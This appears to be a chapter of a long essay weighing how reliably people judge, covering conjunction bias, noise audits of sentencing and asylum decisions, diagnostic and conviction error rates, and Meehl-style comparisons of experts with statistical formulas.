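The finding has partly replicated. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people online how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". It was almost the same, 19.6, for "bank tellers and are feminists", a stricter wording that addresses some critics' suggestion that people read "and" loosely, to include anyone who is either. The effect therefore persisted with both counts and clearer wording, but it did not appear for a second character, James, a college dropout from a family of artists.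 The average estimates for 100 men like him were coherent, at 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 Republicans and artists. Each participant estimated only one description per character, so the Linda result shows a conflict between the groups' averages and does not show that any individual was inconsistent.

### Whether an experiment could show people to be irrational

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2008, a reprint of his 1981 paper) opens with the paradox that psychologists draw bleak conclusions from students' mistakes, yet many of those students go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation.

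*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) explains Cohen's argument that people's underlying ability to reason cannot be faulty. According to Cohen, rules of good reasoning have to be justified by people's intuitions about particular inferences, which philosophers organise into the simplest set of rules that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way, so the description must match the philosophers' rules. Cohen accepted that people often make mistakes, but he attributed them to lapses of attention, limits of memory and similar interference, as when a fluent speaker makes a slip of grammar.

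Stich's strongest objection to Cohen's method is that it assumes everyone has the same underlying ability. People may have learned different ways of reasoning, just as French and English speakers know different grammars. If so, the method produces several sets of rules and no way to choose among them. Treating each person's rules as right would excuse any stupid inference that a person consistently makes, and letting the majority decide would excuse any that most people make. Stich suggests judging people's reasoning by the principles that experts in the relevant type of reasoning accept after reflection.

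This leaves open who counts as an expert, but it fits how people react to their own mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of doctors their answers to the symptom problems, the doctors did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

Even if Cohen's argument succeeded, it would do little to settle who should make decisions, because a doctor's ability to reason well doesn't help a patient if the doctor fails to use it and gives her the wrong advice.

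### Rules of thumb and their surroundings

Under Gigerenzer's alternative, ecological rationality, a way of thinking is good if it works well in the environment where people use it, whether or not it follows the laws of probability. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* gives the example of catching a ball. Players do this without calculating the ball's path. They can run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line at constant speed, which takes them to where it will land.

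Another rule, Take the Best, compares two options on the most informative clue and moves to the next clue only if the options tie. To guess which of two schools has more dropouts, for example, someone might look at attendance first and ignore everything else if attendance differs. Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested simple rules in 20 environments against multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues at once. Take the Best did as well as regression or better, depending on the details of the test.

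A familiar setting can also change how well people handle logic. Stich describes a puzzle in which people must choose which envelopes to turn over to check the rule that every envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are the envelopes showing a vowel or an odd number, because only those could break the rule. In one group of 128 students given a puzzle with the same structure, five got it right. When the rule was that sealed envelopes must carry a certain stamp, 22 of 24 people succeeded.

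But people also use their rules of thumb where those rules don't work. Stich compares them to a toad that learns after one bad meal to avoid a poisonous millipede, yet keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it can hardly move. Judging causes by resemblance may have served hunter-gatherers well, but it is a poor way to find the cause of a cancer or a reactor failure. Courts and hospitals are recent inventions, so anyone who defends a judge's rule of thumb as ecologically rational needs evidence that it works in court.

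Even a good rule may work better when a machine applies it. An article in Behavioral Scientist argues that people apply simple rules inconsistently, whereas an algorithm can apply them the same way every time. Gigerenzer's defence of human thinking rests partly on such rules, so that part of it becomes a case for automation. The article makes an exception for unstable environments, where the past is a poor guide, because most comparisons between people and algorithms have not covered them.

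### Differences in ability and the cost of thinking

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who make errors on one task tend to make them on others too. This points to lasting differences between people, whereas momentary lapses, which Cohen's defence suggests are the cause, would make someone who erred on one task no more likely than anyone else to err on another. They also proposed using these differences to check the standards. If more able people tend to give the textbook answer, it is probably right, and if they don't, the experimenters may have chosen the wrong standard.

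However, the links with ability are modest. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Even at 0.35, differences in intelligence would account for only about 12% of the variation in scores, so choosing clever judges or doctors would not remove the problem.

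The most serious problem with the proposal is that people who do well on tests may simply have learned what examiners want, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the standard is right. It is also unclear how separate rationality and intelligence are. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that rationality might be part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

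In 2020, the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed an account called resource rationality, which builds people's limits into the standard. It defines the best method for a person as the one whose decisions have the highest expected value after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking. An official should stop reading a file when another hour on it would improve that decision by less than the hour would improve the next one. By this standard, a sensible way of working will still produce some mistakes.

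A researcher who chooses the costs after seeing the mistakes can make almost any mistake look optimal. To prevent this, researchers have to measure the costs separately or predict errors that nobody has yet observed.

Showing that someone judged as well as the conditions allowed does not justify those conditions. If a judge does as well as any human could in six minutes, that is a good reason not to blame her, but it is no reason to keep deciding cases this way. The court could give her an hour or leave the prediction to a system that needs less time.

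### Good decisions and good outcomes

Researchers often avoid disputes about rationality by looking at how decisions turn out. This is unreliable for a single decision, because the result also depends on luck. Suppose a doctor ignores a positive mammogram, and missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the table, 9 of the 98 patients with positive mammograms have cancer, so the expected harm of ignoring the result is 9/98 × 100, or about 9.2, while the expected harm of ordering a biopsy is 89/98 × 1, or about 0.9. Ignoring the result is about ten times worse, but it does no harm in 89 of 98 cases, so anyone who judged the doctor by one patient would probably praise her.

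Helzner adds that a score based on outcomes leaves out what the person knew and wanted. A doctor can do harm by acting sensibly on a faulty laboratory report, or get lucky after ignoring a correct one. He thinks outcomes can directly measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that people have the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

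Luck matters less as cases accumulate. Imagine two doctors whose decisions turn out well 85% and 80% of the time, with patients who are equally hard to treat. After 50 patients each, the worse doctor would have the better record about one time in five. After 1,000 patients each, this would happen less than one time in 500.

More cases don't help if the comparison is unfair. If the better doctor gets the sicker patients, a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The doctors being compared also need similar information, or the comparison will partly measure who had the better files. Researchers have to be able to see the outcome whichever way the decision went, which is often impossible in bail cases. The outcome they measure also has to cover the purpose of the decision. A doctor who refers every patient for every test may find the most cancers and still be a bad doctor,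 because the tests lead to cost, anxiety and unnecessary surgery.

When all of this holds, a long record is good evidence of how well a person decides, and equally good evidence for a machine. It can't show whether a particular defendant got a fair hearing, and it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Someone who causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 without one. Someone ten times as dangerous still has a 37% chance. A clean record of that length does little to distinguish them, and a reviewer would learn more by examining how each decides.

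## How often people fall short, and what it costs

Researchers can measure one kind of error without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people and comparing their decisions. When the truth comes out later, as it does for some diagnoses and convictions, they can count mistakes directly. Both methods have found a great deal of error, but neither gives an overall error rate for human judgment.

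### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error in one direction across a set of judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Suppose five judges sentence the same offender to 3, 4, 7, 8 and 8 years, and the right sentence is 5. Their average is 6 years, so they have a bias of one year towards severity, and the wide variation among their sentences is noise.

To see how much each problem adds to the total error, call one judge's sentence x, the average sentence m and the right sentence t. The judge's error has a part that the whole group shares and a part that is the judge's own:

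x − t = (m − t) + (x − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (m − t)² + 2(m − t)(x − m) + (x − m)². The next step is to average this over all the judges. The middle term becomes zero, because distances above and below an average cancel out. What remains is:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the sentences, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The variance is the square of the noise.

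| Sentence (x) | Error (x − 5) | Squared error | Distance from average (x − 6) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average: 6** | **1** | **5.4** | **0** | **4.4** |

The mean squared error is 5.4, the sum of the squared bias (1) and the noise variance (4.4). If the judges corrected their shared severity but still disagreed as much as before, the error would fall only to 4.4. If they all gave 6 years, it would fall to 1.

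This matters for automation because a fixed formula produces no noise. A formula that gave this offender 7 years would have twice the judges' bias, but its squared error would be 4, compared with 5.4 for the judges. It would do worse than the judges only if it missed the right sentence by more than about 2.3 years, the square root of 5.4.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use this equation to argue that organisations should take noise as seriously as bias. They also describe two problems with it. It needs a true value, and nobody can look up the true sentence for a robbery, so the 5 in the example is an assumption. Squaring counts a two-year error as four times as bad as a one-year error, and treats a sentence that is too long as no worse than one that is too short by the same amount, which many people would reject. Measuring noise doesn't require a true value, though, because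 the last two columns of the table would be the same whatever the right sentence was.

### Giving many people the same case

Kahneman and his co-authors call an experiment of this kind a noise audit. They ran one at an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums and whose claims adjusters estimate what claims will cost. Executives wrote five realistic cases for each group. Each employee worked alone on two or three of them, without knowing that the study was about disagreement. For pairs of employees who had seen the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two.

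The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, while most executives had expected 10% or less. At 55%, one underwriter asks for $9,500 and another for $16,700, and the customer's quote depends on who happens to be free. One senior executive put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both lost customers and underpriced contracts. The cost is one insider's estimate, but the disagreement is a solid finding because everyone had the same file.

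In their 2016 article *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe audits at two financial firms where the average differences between people's judgments were 48% and 60%. Experience didn't seem to help, since the figures were 46% and 62% among people with at least five years in the job. People also judge the same case differently on different occasions. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

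For the best-known audit of judges, *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited federal judges across the United States in 1979 and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders. A card for each offender gave seven facts, such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and whether he had pleaded guilty. The main analysis covers 208 judges. The average prison term was seven years, and *Noise* calculates that two randomly chosen judges would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. In one fraud case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the harshest was life in prison.

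The facts of the case accounted for 45% of the variation in prison terms. Differences in how severe judges were overall accounted for 21%, and another 23% came from judges reacting differently to particular facts, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Differences between judges therefore accounted for 44% of the variation, about as much as the facts of the case.

Some of that reflects real disagreement rather than carelessness. Clancy and colleagues also asked judges what each sentence was meant to achieve, and in most cases no majority agreed on a single aim, such as deterrence or rehabilitation. A judge who thinks fraud is as serious as robbery may have considered the matter carefully. But the offender's sentence still depends on which judge he gets, because the legal system has not settled how serious fraud is and leaves individual judges to reach different answers.

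How much judges disagree in real courts is less certain. Kahneman and his co-authors suspect that the audit understates the disagreement, because real cases contain more facts to disagree about. Clancy and colleagues accept that the extra facts might instead make judges agree more. Records of actual sentences give some support to the second view. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges who had similar caseloads and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. The comparable figure in the audit, counting only differences in overall severity, is about 39%. The audit's figure may be higher partly because it drew judges from the whole country, including regions where sentences are harsher. Comparing averages also misses disagreement between judges who are equally severe overall but severe towards different people.

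Federal sentencing guidelines reduced the gap that Anderson and colleagues measured to about 11%. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. According to *Noise*, the law professor Crystal Yang studied nearly 400,000 defendants and found that the extra time a defendant served for drawing a harsh judge then doubled from 2.8 months. In a survey, 75% of federal judges preferred the advisory system and 3% the mandatory one. Many judges objected that strict guidelines kept them from responding to the particulars of a case, which is Aristotle's complaint about general laws. The complaint may be right about some cases, but the disparities show that when judges are freer to respond to particulars, a defendant's sentence also depends more on which judge hears the case.

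### Asylum decisions in the same court

Random assignment allows a similar comparison with real cases. If a court assigns asylum claims at random, judges who decide enough of them should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a report by a research group that analyses US government records, compares judges who had decided at least 100 claims over six years. In half of the 65 courts with more than one such judge, the highest and lowest denial rates were at least 46 percentage points apart.

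The widest gap was in San Francisco. In TRAC's next edition, *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one judge there had granted 97.1% of claims and another 4.8%. In New York, the highest and lowest grant rates were 92.4% and 2.6%.

Figures like these imply a minimum error rate, even though nobody knows which claims were valid. Suppose half of the San Francisco claims deserved to succeed. Then the generous judge wrongly granted at least 47% of her cases, and the strict judge wrongly denied at least 45% of his. If more claims deserved to succeed, her minimum falls and his rises by the same amount. The two error rates always add up to at least 92%, provided both judges had the same mix of claims and each claim had a right answer.

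The first of those conditions is doubtful at the extremes. Some judges handle specialised lists of cases, and two judges whose six-year records cover different years may have worked under different policies. Large courts also tend to have wider gaps because they have more judges. In the 2024 report, San Francisco had 50 judges. Omaha had three, and their denial rates were within seven percentage points of one another. But differences between cases are unlikely to explain most of the gaps. In a 2008 study, the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, adjusted statistically for those differences. In 14 of 19 courts, the most generous judge was still at least four times as likely as the strictest to grant asylum to people who had applied before the government tried to deport them.

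More recent figures show why agreement among judges is not enough. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges granted only 5.5% of claims in June 2026, down from more than half at one point in the Biden presidency. The Trump administration had replaced many of the judges, but long-serving ones changed too. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout 2021–26, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Judges who deny nearly every claim have little room to disagree. A court that denied every claim would have no noise, so it would look like an improvement in an audit that measured only noise, even though it would send back every refugee with a valid claim.

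### Biases and shortcuts

Experiments with professional judges have found several of the biases that psychologists first found in students. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges written cases at a conference. One was a claim for a serious injury worth far more than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Judges who first had to rule on a hopeless motion arguing that the claim fell below the minimum awarded an average of $882,000, which was 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw the motion. This effect of an irrelevant figure on a later estimate is called anchoring.

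The same study tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Judges read about a lawsuit and were told one of three outcomes of the appeal. When asked which outcome had been most likely beforehand, they tended to pick the one they had been told. But judges were less prone than other groups to two of the five biases in the study. In later experiments by the same researchers, knowing that a police search had found something made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had good reason to search. Legal rules about searches may help judges ignore what a search found.

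Asylum decisions show signs of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is due. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they had granted the one before, though the previous applicant's success has nothing to do with the danger the next one faces at home. The effect is tiny compared with the gaps between judges in the same court, so which judge hears a claim matters much more than how the previous claim was decided.

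Judges also seem to use fewer facts than they say they do. In the 1970s, the psychologists Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni compared how San Diego judges decided bail in written cases and in real hearings. The judges gave a lot of weight to the defendant's ties to the area in the written cases, as the law required, but in court they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. For *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts. Magistrates are supposed to weigh the offence, the defendant's record, his community ties and more. In one of the courts, Dhami could predict most decisions from whether the prosecution had asked for restrictions, whether an earlier court had imposed them, and whether the police had. This rule predicted the decisions better than a formula that weighed all the recorded facts.

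The number is somewhat higher in other studies cited by Clancy and colleagues, in which people deciding sentences and parole used no more than about five factors. In their own audit, most facts added to or subtracted from the sentence and seldom changed one another's meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges see each case as a unique whole, although the audit used cards with seven facts, which left little room for subtlety.

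Using three facts isn't necessarily a mistake, since simple rules sometimes predict as well as complicated ones. The prosecutor may also have considered many facts before making a recommendation. But a magistrate who copies the prosecution adds little judgment, and if he tells the defendant that he weighed everything, he is giving the wrong reasons for his decision. A simple model that matches his decisions doesn't prove that he thinks this way, because the facts usually favor the same decision, and a magistrate who weighed them all carefully would reach many of the same answers.

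### Parole decisions before and after meals

The most famous evidence against judges, a 2011 study of parole decisions in Israel by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, is also some of the weakest. Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* reports that the study covered 1,112 hearings over ten months, in which eight judges ruled on inmates of four prisons. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, about 65% of prisoners got a favourable ruling. The rate fell to almost zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal. The researchers suggested that tired or hungry judges fall back on the easy option of refusing parole.

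That explanation works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to their strength. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, collected records of 227 more decisions and interviewed lawyers and a judge from the parole panels. They learned that the board tries to finish one prison's cases before it takes a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually go last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weak cases would therefore be concentrated before each meal even if hunger had no effect on the judges. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, answered that their data did not support this alternative explanation.

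Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found another problem by simulating judges who are unaffected by hunger. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. If they take seven minutes and refusals take five, a judge who has six minutes left before lunch and can tell roughly how long the next case will need will start it only if it looks like a refusal. Otherwise she will leave it until after lunch. The last ruling of the session is then always a refusal, and the first ruling after lunch is more likely to be favourable. Glöckner's simulations suggest that the original study overestimated the effect, but they don't show that it is zero.

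Evidence from elsewhere does not support a general rule that hungry judges are harsh. Wu (2025), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"*, reanalyzed a study of courts in Pakistan and India and reproduced its main result, that Muslim judges acquitted about 10% more often for each additional hour of fasting. Ramadan is also a month of religious reflection, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of hunger either.

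*Noise* repeats the parole finding without mentioning these objections, and Prospect's review of the book, *Signal failure*, criticises it for using challenged studies, including one about judges. As evidence of inconsistency, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, cite a similar finding that US immigration judges deny more claims on hot days, but the legal scholar Holger Spamann later corrected errors in the data, added more years and found no effect. The case that judges are inconsistent does not depend on either finding, because audits and studies using random assignment have found larger differences by sounder methods.

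### Wrong and late diagnoses

Inconsistent judgments show that somebody is wrong, but not how much harm results. Medicine has better evidence on harm, because a disease that a doctor misses often becomes apparent later.

Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, combined three studies in which doctors reviewed patients' records. Two of the studies used computers to find suspicious patterns, such as an unplanned return soon after a visit. The researchers counted an error when the record already contained enough information for a correct or earlier diagnosis. They estimated that about 5% of US adults who see a doctor outside hospital, or 12 million people, experience such an error each year, and that about half of the errors could cause serious harm.

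Diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and about 371,000 of those people die. This is the most widely cited estimate of the harm, and it comes from Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. For each of several dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those patients who suffer serious harm. They then extended the result to other diseases.

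That number of deaths would be roughly one in eight of all deaths in the country, which is a reason for caution. Mistakes in any of the multiplied figures carry through to the total, and some patients with a late diagnosis would have died anyway. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach et al., 2024) is a more direct study of a different group. Trained physicians reviewed the records of 2,428 patients at 29 US hospitals. They found a diagnostic error in 23% of cases, but judged that an error had contributed to a lower share of deaths, 6.6%. These were some of the sickest patients in the hospitals, so 23% is not the error rate for an ordinary admission.

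The reviewers also knew how each case had ended, which exposes them to hindsight bias. A symptom that looks like an obvious warning after a patient has died may have looked trivial on the day. Reviewers can also undercount errors, because they can't find a mistake if nobody wrote down the symptom. And some diagnostic errors are not failures of judgment, such as when a clinic loses a test result. The evidence supports the conclusion that diagnostic error seriously harms hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, though the death toll could easily be half the headline figure or less. Showing how many of those patients software would have saved requires a direct comparison.

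### Wrongful convictions

Criminal courts rarely learn that they have convicted an innocent person. Death sentences are a partial exception, because lawyers and judges keep examining these cases for years. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, found that 117 of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004, or 1.6%, had been exonerated by the end of 2004.

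The true share of innocent people must be higher, because many prisoners had their sentences reduced to life in prison, and far fewer people then looked into their cases. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. They estimated what share of prisoners would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution, and under the same scrutiny, for 21 years. Their estimate was 4.1%, or about 300 people, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%.

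The researchers consider this a conservative estimate, since some innocent prisoners would not prove their case even in 21 years. But it could be too high if a few exonerated people were guilty, or if the prisoners who left death row were more likely to be guilty than those who stayed. The figure can't be applied to burglary or drug cases, because police are under more pressure to solve murders and most people convicted of lesser crimes plead guilty.

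DNA testing can check a verdict even if nobody has doubted it. Roman, Walsh and colleagues (2012), in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction*, analysed the results of tests on blood and other evidence found in the Virginia state laboratory's files from the 1970s and 1980s. In 5% of the murder and sexual assault convictions, the physical evidence did not come from the convicted person. In sexual assault cases, the tests excluded the convicted person and supported exoneration in 8% to 15% of convictions, depending on how the researchers treated unclear results. These trials took place before DNA testing, which now prevents some of the same mistakes.

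A few per cent is a reasonable estimate of the rate of wrongful convictions for the gravest crimes, but nobody has a good estimate for other crimes. The National Registry of Exonerations lists more than 3,500 people whom US courts have cleared since 1989, and they spent about nine years in prison on average. Not all of these convictions reflect bad judgment by judges and juries. A jury may weigh the evidence sensibly and still convict an innocent person because it believed a confident but mistaken witness. There is even less evidence on how often guilty people go free, because almost nobody reopens an acquittal.

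### Why nobody knows the overall rate

No figure exists for how often people judge well in serious decisions, so there is no overall rate to compare a machine against. More data alone would not supply one.

People notice failures more than successes. The news covers released defendants who kill someone, but not those who go back to work. A long list of scandals therefore doesn't show how many good decisions there were for each failure. *Noise* also points out that professionals agree easily about terrible decisions, and that reviewing those decisions may strengthen their belief that they agree about ordinary ones.

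The opposite problem is that many failures go undetected. Kahneman and colleagues observe that loan officers almost never find out what happens to the applicants they reject. Even formal review covers only a small part of what officials do. Suppose a tribunal makes 1,000 decisions, the losers appeal 50 of them, and a higher court overturns ten. The error rate would appear to be 20% of appeals or 1% of all decisions. The real rate could be much higher than either if most people with a good case can't afford a lawyer.

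An overall error rate would also depend on which cases were counted. A hospital could lower its doctors' rate by including thousands of patients with obvious colds. The people counting would first have to agree on one standard of good judgment. An error rate for one kind of decision, such as diagnosing strokes in an emergency department, is more useful than an overall rate for choosing between people and machines.

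### When experience makes people trustworthy

Even where no one has counted the errors, it may be possible to tell whether a profession gives its members a chance to become good. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches saved lives. Despite their very different views, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can see indicate what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

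Chess meets both conditions, and intensive care nursing for newborns, one of Klein and Kahneman's examples, meets them to a fair degree. Experienced nurses could recognise that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Infections produce similar signs in many babies, and the nurse usually learns within a day or two whether she was right. A nurse's view of how a child will do at school deserves much less trust, because she seldom sees the children again.

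Judges who predict crime are in a much worse position. Whether someone reoffends depends on jobs, friends and luck that nobody can foresee at the hearing, and the judge may not learn the outcome for years, if ever. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in Essex County, New Jersey, in which judges recorded how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between these forecasts and outcomes 20 years later was about 0.2, so the forecasts accounted for only about 4% of the variation in outcomes. Predicting over 20 years is hard, and the sentences may have changed what people did, but a judge with such a record should not rely on a feeling about a defendant.

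Asylum judges get even less feedback. They rarely learn what happened to someone they sent home, and a successful appeal shows only that another official disagreed. Since 2006 they have been able to compare their denial rates, which TRAC publishes for every judge. In New York, the rates ran from 9.5% to 91.6% in TRAC's 2007 report and from 3.2% to 92.6% in its 2024 report. The judges could see that they disagreed but not who was right, and the range was no narrower after 17 years.

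## Experts and formulas on the same questions

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better from the same information. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* covered questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Researchers have since compared the two in well over a hundred studies, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

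### What Meehl asked

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the narrow conditions under which Meehl compared experts with formulas. The question must have a short list of possible outcomes, such as reoffending or not. The expert and the formula must get the same facts about each person. Both are scored on how well they predict on average over many people, however persuasive the expert's reasoning about any one person may be. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

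A formula here means any procedure that always turns the same facts into the same prediction, and those facts can include human impressions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. It tested a scale of 30 items from the patient's history and psychiatric examination, with weights chosen by hand. Some items were as vague as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted the outcome correctly about 81% of the time and the hospital's psychiatrists about 45%. The psychiatrists could evidently observe things that mattered, but they were much worse than the scale at combining them into a prediction.

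### The record since 1928

The earliest comparison Meehl found was about parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men released from Illinois prisons, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht also reports how Burgess's method compared with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 cases.

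| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points (10 or more predicts success) | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" on hard cases, while the points produced a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl put the sample at 3,000 men and the number of psychiatrists at three. They report that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account, a clerk with a checklist did at least about as well overall as trained psychiatrists with access to the same facts.

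In a 1943 study, college counsellors and a formula both predicted students' first-year grades. The counsellors had aptitude scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. The formula used only the aptitude score and school grades. For women, the counsellors and the formula did about equally well. For men, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.45 with actual grades, and the counsellors' at 0.35.

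Grove later gathered every such study he could find on health or human behaviour, 136 in total. He and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap was big enough to matter in practice, for example 60% correct against 50%. (Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points, but this example implies ten.) In the final version, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, formulas did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were close in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies where clinicians did better had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field where experts should be in charge. The clinicians' experience and years of training made little difference.

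*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In the studies with the strictest methods, statistical formulas were about 13% more accurate than practitioners. By Recht's count, the formula did better in 52% of the paper's 48 comparisons, the two were about equal in 38%, and the practitioner did better in 10%.

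*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. The figures are correlations between the predictions and what people went on to do.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
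| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

A formula's weights predict less well in a new sample than in the one they were fitted to. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's lead over experts disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but its lead on job performance is large. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if it leaves the final weighing to experts.

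These reviews show that formulas are seldom worse than experts and often moderately better, a less dramatic result than some summaries of Meehl suggest. In nearly half of Grove's studies, the two were close. When they perform equally well, the formula is still preferable if it costs less, and Meehl once calculated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But even the better method predicts human behaviour poorly. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and 0.28 for about 8%.

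The studies also gave the experts an advantage in information. In most of them, the clinician had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had information the clinician lacked.

### Formulas that copy the expert

A formula can do better than the expert it imitates. To build one, a researcher asks an expert to predict the grades of, say, 100 applicants from their files, and then finds the weights that best reproduce the expert's answers. The researcher never looks at the grades the applicants went on to earn. The formula still usually predicts those grades better than the expert did, which Kuncel and colleagues call one of the most striking findings in this research.

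Psychologists explain this with an equation called the lens model, which breaks an expert's accuracy into parts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use this version, where r is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the outcomes:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re measures how well the best weighted formula can predict the outcome from the available facts. G measures how closely the expert's usual weights match the best ones. Rs measures how consistently she sticks to her usual weights. C is positive if she tends to depart from them in the right direction when the best formula is wrong. The model of the expert applies her usual weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × Re.

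Suppose Re is 0.6, G is 0.9, Rs is 0.8 and C is zero. The expert's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.43, and her model's is 0.54. To match the model, she would need a C of about 0.23, which means her departures from her own habits would have to contain insight. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, so an expert who feels she is responding to the individual case is mostly being inconsistent.

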